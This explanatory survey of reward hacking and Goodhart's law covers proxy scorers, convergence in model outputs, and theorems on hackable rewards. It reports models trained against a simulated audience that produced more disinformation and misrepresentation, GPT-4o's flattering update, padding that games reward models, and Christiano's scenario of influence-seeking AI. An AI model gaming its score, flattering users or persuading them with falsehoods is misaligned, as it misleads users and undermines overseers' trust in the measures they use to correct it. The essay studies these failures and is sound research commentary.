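GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 audience members, so a bias in that model could affect every vote. El and Zou mention that the audience may prefer messages in its own style. In that case, training could teach Qwen and Llama to write more like GPT-4o-mini without making them more persuasive to people.

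They tested this concern for one run, in which Llama was trained with text feedback to write sales pitches. Human participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), nearly the same rate as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the gain carried over to people's stated choices, though participants didn't have to buy anything.

The harms depended more on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language rose on average with both audiences, but election disinformation rose on average only with the biographical audience. If the buyers are AI agents, a simulated audience is closer to the real one, and its failure to check claims is a problem in the market as well as in the experiment.

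### The judge or the writing tool

Texts written with language models can become more alike even if no model judges them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars from 2021 with revisions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which were given the same drafts and expert feedback. The students made small changes, which shifted the essays' meaning in various directions. All three models changed the essays much more and in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. Their versions were less varied than the students' revisions and unlike any of the human essays.

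Convergence among résumés is hard to attribute to employers' software, because résumés will probably become more alike if applicants start using language models, whether a person or a model reads them. Models from different companies give some similar answers, so résumés may converge even when applicants use different tools. A language-model judge may still contribute indirectly by giving applicants a reason to use a model.

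Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring could lock in the style of the dominant model, but they did not measure whether résumés became more alike. Allouah and colleagues come closer to testing for convergence, because their seller used the judge's purchases to choose what to imitate, but they measured sales rather than the similarity of product titles.

El and Zou's figures offer a limited test, because both of their models learned from the same audience. Qwen's and Llama's rates of social media disinformation differed by 6.1 percentage points before training and by 0.7 afterwards. But the difference in populist language grew from 3.7 points to 4.9, and the other three differences changed little. The figures also measure only how often particular problems occur, and two models can mislead people equally often in quite different words.

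The same kind of experiment could separate the judge's effect from the writing tool's. Researchers could train Qwen and Llama against several judges from different companies, then compare the wording and content of the models' messages. If the two models' messages became more alike when they shared a judge than when they had different ones, the judge would explain the difference. A similar test with job seekers could give everyone the same writing tool and randomly assign each person feedback from one of two judges or no feedback.

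## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Scorer learned from | Producer | Does it see the score? | Retraining | What became more alike | What kept variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a known true score | Choices by a larger model or by people | Language model in training | Yes | Policy, and in some runs the scorer | List format across separate policies | Restarting from the original policy |
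| One chatbot's answers | People's choices | Language model in training | Yes | Policy | Answers to the same prompt | Extra weight on variety or on unusual good answers |
| Rival companies' chatbots | Mostly unpublished data | Models from many companies | Yes, from their own developers' scorers | Varies by company | Some answers, such as the river metaphor (cause unknown) | Topics without an obvious answer |
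| Goblins and selection loops | Unpublished for ChatGPT, simulated tastes in the theory | Successive versions of a generator | Yes | Generator | Creature words, and in simulations almost everything | Fresh real data, very different tastes |
| Arena and GPT-4o | Visitors' votes and users' ratings | Companies and their models | Yes, partly through private tests | Ranking and models | Possibly tone and formatting (no measured trend) | Not tested |
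| Image generators | People's choices between pictures | Image generator | Yes | Generator | Faces, poses and finish | Early steps by the original generator |
| Recommendation systems | Clicks, viewing and ratings | Creators | Indirectly, through views | Scorer, while creators adapt | Items in simulations | Exposure for the best match, rewards for expected variety |
| Language-model judges | Training text and preference data | Applicants and sellers | Rarely, though sellers can run tests | Usually none | Not measured, except in essays that no model judged | Not tested |

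In each case, a scorer reduces many qualities to one number, and producers have a reason to change whatever raises that number most easily. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this reduction compression. They call traits that still affect the score afterwards, such as excessive length or high contrast in pictures, "survivor features". Strong optimisation then amplifies those traits. They also warn that scorers and policies can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

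This account fits length, flattery and polish well. It fits the loss of variety less well, because a scorer that gives several outputs the same score favours none of them, and ideal training with a KL penalty keeps their relative proportions unchanged. Variety shrinks only when scores differ, and those differences may be entirely justified. Shared blind spots are not inevitable. When Wolf and colleagues refitted their reward models on new outputs, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together on average.

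### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can weaken its connection to the goal (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also picks a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to beat, using Bayes' rule. Suppose one chatbot leads the average by 40 points after a few votes, and another leads by 20 after many. If 25% of the variation among scores is real with few votes and 90% is real with many, the expected leads are 10 and 18 points, so the second chatbot is the better choice. But when all the scores are equally reliable,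 the correction shrinks every expected lead by the same proportion, so the choice stays the same.

This variant applies to best-of-n selection against a reward model and to companies that test many private variants on Arena. It may also apply to rival companies' chatbots, since the reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested tracked human ratings only loosely. But random errors would make the chatbots alike only if their scorers made the same errors.

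*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart hardly resembles Goodhart's original law, which was about a statistical relationship collapsing under pressure. The objection is reasonable, because ordinary noise reduces the benefit of selecting harder but doesn't reverse it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The scorer may have learned a straight line from a range in which the true curve looked straight, or the relationship itself may change, as when an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Gao and colleagues' explanation for the falling gold score fits this type, because it involves answers far longer than any in the proxy's training data.

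Image scorers fit the pattern less closely. People tend to prefer polished images for ordinary prompts, but not when they ask for a blurred photograph. The different request changes the relationship between polish and preference, even if the score is far from extreme.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the measure instead of selecting by it. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. In a subtler one, a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two related tests both rise, but scores on one now predict scores on the other less well, because students differ less in the shared skill.

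In several cases, a feature can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to reward. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up without improving the advice. Creature words may have raised ChatGPT's Nerdy reward without making its answers more playful. Annotators with typicality bias favor a policy that writes more typical text, even if the text is no more useful, so part of the narrowing in a single chatbot's answers fits this pattern. The effect of attractive faces on image scorers fits too, because researchers raised the scores by editing attractiveness alone.

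Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The second party's role distinguishes this variant from causal Goodhart. When a teacher changes grades, the case is causal if the teacher chose the measure, and adversarial if someone else uses the grades to judge the teacher.

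Companies on Arena, job applicants, sellers and creators all have goals of their own, so their cases can be classed as adversarial. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* considers this category too broad to be very useful. It covers both an applicant who uses a language model to polish a true summary and a seller whose model makes up what a product is made of. The measure misses some of what the employer wanted to know, while the customer also receives false information.

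Other parts of the cases fit none of the four variants, because the measure keeps tracking its goal and outputs can still become more alike. In Ferbach and colleagues' selection loop, the reward is what people prefer. In Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt's models of creators, the platform predicts each item's value correctly. The majority that preference training amplifies can also be a real majority.

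### When a score leaves something out

Scores often omit variety, among other qualities. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to an omitted quality when it competes for resources with those the score includes.

In their model, people value L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute has a minimum level. A machine keeps increasing a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and increase the proxy further.

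Their main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with illustrative starting levels and a minimum of zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
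|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, it reduces total value. The last step is the most wasteful, raising the proxy by 0.14 while lowering total value by 1.86.

A low final value for the omitted attributes may do little harm, since people may not care much about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a stronger theorem about when the loss can exceed any limit. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources.

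The theorem requires that the proxy stays fixed, that the machine eventually maximises it, and that raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Few of the cases clearly meet all three conditions.

Recommendation systems come closest to fitting the assumption that diversity competes with the platform's score. Users have limited attention, creators have limited budgets, and in Eilat and Rosenfeld's simulation diversity fell when the platform trained only for accuracy. But when users have very different tastes, a platform that shows each person the best match can encourage creators to specialise, even if its score doesn't measure diversity. Diversity then rises with the score, and the assumption doesn't hold.

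The variety of a chatbot's answers only partly fits this pattern. Training can reduce variety in exchange for a slightly higher average score, but a KL penalty stops the process before the score reaches its maximum. The loss of variety is also limited, because a model cannot become less varied than one that always gives the same answer.

Training to please voters or customers does not always weaken qualities that the score doesn't measure. Singh and colleagues' chatbot more than doubled its win rate when they added Arena data to its training, while its score on a knowledge test barely changed. In El and Zou's experiment, social media disinformation rose for Qwen but fell for Llama, although both models became more popular. The image scorers show a clearer loss, since training on them made generators less likely to produce unpolished images when prompted to. Nobody has identified a valuable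 quality that the creature words displaced in the goblin case.

The theorem also leaves out a problem the cases share, because its proxy contains only things people value. A real scorer can reward padding, which has no value, so producers can waste resources as well as divide them badly among good things.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to forbid changes to the omitted attributes. A KL penalty is a cruder version of this, since it discourages all changes, including useful ones. The second is to keep updating the proxy. People work out how much value a little more of each attribute would add per unit of resources, then include the attributes with the highest ratios in the proxy. In the example, those are revenue and engagement at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, the ratios are equal and the machine should stop.

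This second method guarantees progress only over short steps, and only if the machine doesn't waste resources. Without that last condition, the best guarantee comes from switching the machine off immediately. The method also requires people to know the current levels of all the attributes, including those they left out because they couldn't measure them. OpenAI's planned use of long-term satisfaction is an update of this kind and faces the same difficulty.

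### What it would take for a score to be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a developer could optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. They compare policies by their average scores. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can never reduce the true score.

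"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above a set that is worth more, even though it omits the kitchen.

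Letting the robot act at random removes this protection. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, while their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If a policy's probabilities can be set freely, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true score does. This is because a policy's average score is a weighted sum, and unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or that act almost without randomness, are considered.

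The result is discouraging for reward models because language models choose their words at random. Even a proxy that ranks every individual answer correctly can favor a worse way of choosing among them. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy gives them 0, 5 and 6. Always giving the middle answer has a proxy score of 5 and a true score of 1, while a coin flip between the other two has an average proxy score of 3 and an average true score of 5.

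Although this proxy is hackable, fully optimising it does no harm, because the resulting policy would always give the third answer, which is the best one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Some hackable pairs also matter less than others. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would give such a policy a low score.

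The result is less severe when choosing from a fixed number of policies. As long as the policies don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true score. A company choosing among 27 finished chatbots is in this position, though Arena's votes aren't guaranteed to be such a proxy. Once the company trains a new model on the votes, the set of possible policies is no longer fixed.

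*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of a hackable proxy that is closer to what a developer needs to know. Given a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true score, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true score than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. A gold score that rises and then loses part of its gain shows overoptimisation, but the proxy is hackable under this definition only if maximising it would bring the score below where it started.

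### Rare errors and strong optimisation

Whether strong optimisation ends in harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. Suppose an answer's score equals its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. If the score is 10 above average, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10, so a high score is good evidence of quality.

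Extreme errors are much more common when the error distribution is heavy-tailed. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, a score of 10 is about 70,000 times as likely to come from average quality and an error of 10 as from an even split between quality and error. Answers selected for extreme scores are then no better on average than answers picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one occurs. In the calculation above, independent errors make extreme selection useless. It would be harmful only if outputs with very large errors were also worse than average.

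*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of the harmful case. A language model has three possible outputs, each scored 60% on true acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature.

| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

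The scorer correlates well with acceptability on ordinary samples (0.88), but it gives its highest score to output 3, the least acceptable output. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of size β gives the following results.

| β | Share of output 3 | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
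| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, which is an improvement. Only strong training brings out the rare output. By the end of training, acceptability is far below its starting value, so this proxy is hackable by the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as well.

All the numbers in the example lie between 0 and 1, so its errors don't have a heavy tail in the mathematical sense. But it shows the same danger on a small scale, because an output too rare to affect the correlation can still determine where strong optimisation ends. The result is also very sensitive to that output's score. If its spurious feature were 0.9 instead of 1.0, its score would be 0.60, and strong training would end with output 1, whose acceptability is 0.9. The correlation on ordinary samples would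 hardly change.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful kind of failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. They see no way to find the breaking point in advance, so they conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise. The example supports their concern about the breaking point, because 2,000 ordinary samples would contain only about 40 copies of output 3, and a real hack could be far rarer. Gao and colleagues did extrapolate successfully with their formula, but they had the gold score to fit it to. Their curves also show that a true score can decline slowly rather than collapse. Researchers would have to measure how often real scorers have the dangerous kind of error, because a theorem about tails or a three-output example cannot show this.

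### Getting what society can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, applies the idea of a failing measure to society as a whole. He distinguishes goals that people can pursue by trial and error from goals they can't. A campaigner can test which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate. Helping that person work out whether the candidate would be good for society is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

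He argues that machine learning will make people much better at the first kind of goal. Companies and governments will use measures such as profit, reported crime or stated satisfaction in place of what they want. For a while, people will notice and fix measures that go wrong. As the economy grows more complex, fixing them will require trial and error, which will depend on further measures. Society could then gradually lose control of its direction, even while most measures improve. The other half of the essay makes a separate argument about AI systems that seek influence.

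The main objection is that people have always used imperfect measures and often correct them. Courts, journalists, competitors and dissatisfied customers all supply evidence that the original measure leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating proxies gives this objection some theoretical support. Christiano would reply that such correction works only while people can still recognise what has gone wrong. Better AI might also help people measure things that are now hard to measure, such as the long-term effects of advice. A society that gets only what it measures could still be better off than before if the measures are good enough.

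The cases support the first part of the argument. The GPT-4o update pleased users but made the model's advice less frank, and Qwen's social media posts in El and Zou's experiment became more popular but less accurate. In both cases, the measured response was immediate, while any harm would have come later.

The cases suggest that people can still correct a flawed measure. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days and filtered goblins out of its training data, and Arena changed its rules. However, flattery and goblins are easy to notice in a single conversation. Someone who gets a good joke from a chatbot can't tell that everyone else got the same one, so public complaints are a much weaker safeguard against lost variety.

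### Lower quality and lower variety

A falling true score and a loss of variety can each occur alone, but they can also occur together. In Gans's example with the strongest training, all the answers are identical and bad.

The selection loop reduces variety while average reward rises, even when the reward is exactly what people want. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, by contrast, specialised creators may offer more variety but lower quality.

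Skalse and colleagues judge a policy by its average score, which helps explain why the two failures can occur separately. If a policy mixes two answers, its average score lies between theirs, so it can never score higher than a policy that always gives the better answer. Even a perfectly accurate score for individual answers therefore gives no reason to offer both. To reward variety, a developer has to score sets of answers or add a separate term such as entropy.

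Gans shows why variety can matter even if each answer's score is accurate. When training uses one fixed weighting of several qualities, strong optimisation leaves little choice for people with different priorities. Suppose a model gives a brief answer and a full answer equally often. The brief one rates 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for detail, and the full one has the reverse. With 60% of the weight on brevity and the rest on detail, the brief answer scores 0.66 and the full one 0.54. At β = 0.01, training makes the brief answer over 160,000 times as common as the full one.

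The average rises from 0.60 to 0.66 for users who share those weights, but falls from 0.60 to 0.42 for users who put 80% of the weight on detail. If four in five users belong to the first group, the overall average still rises to 0.612, so a developer who tracks only that average will see a small success.

Gans suggests keeping the model's outputs broad and selecting among them once a user's priorities are known. This takes more computation, because the system has to write several answers to each request and choose among them. If it can write only one or two, training the preference into the model may work better.
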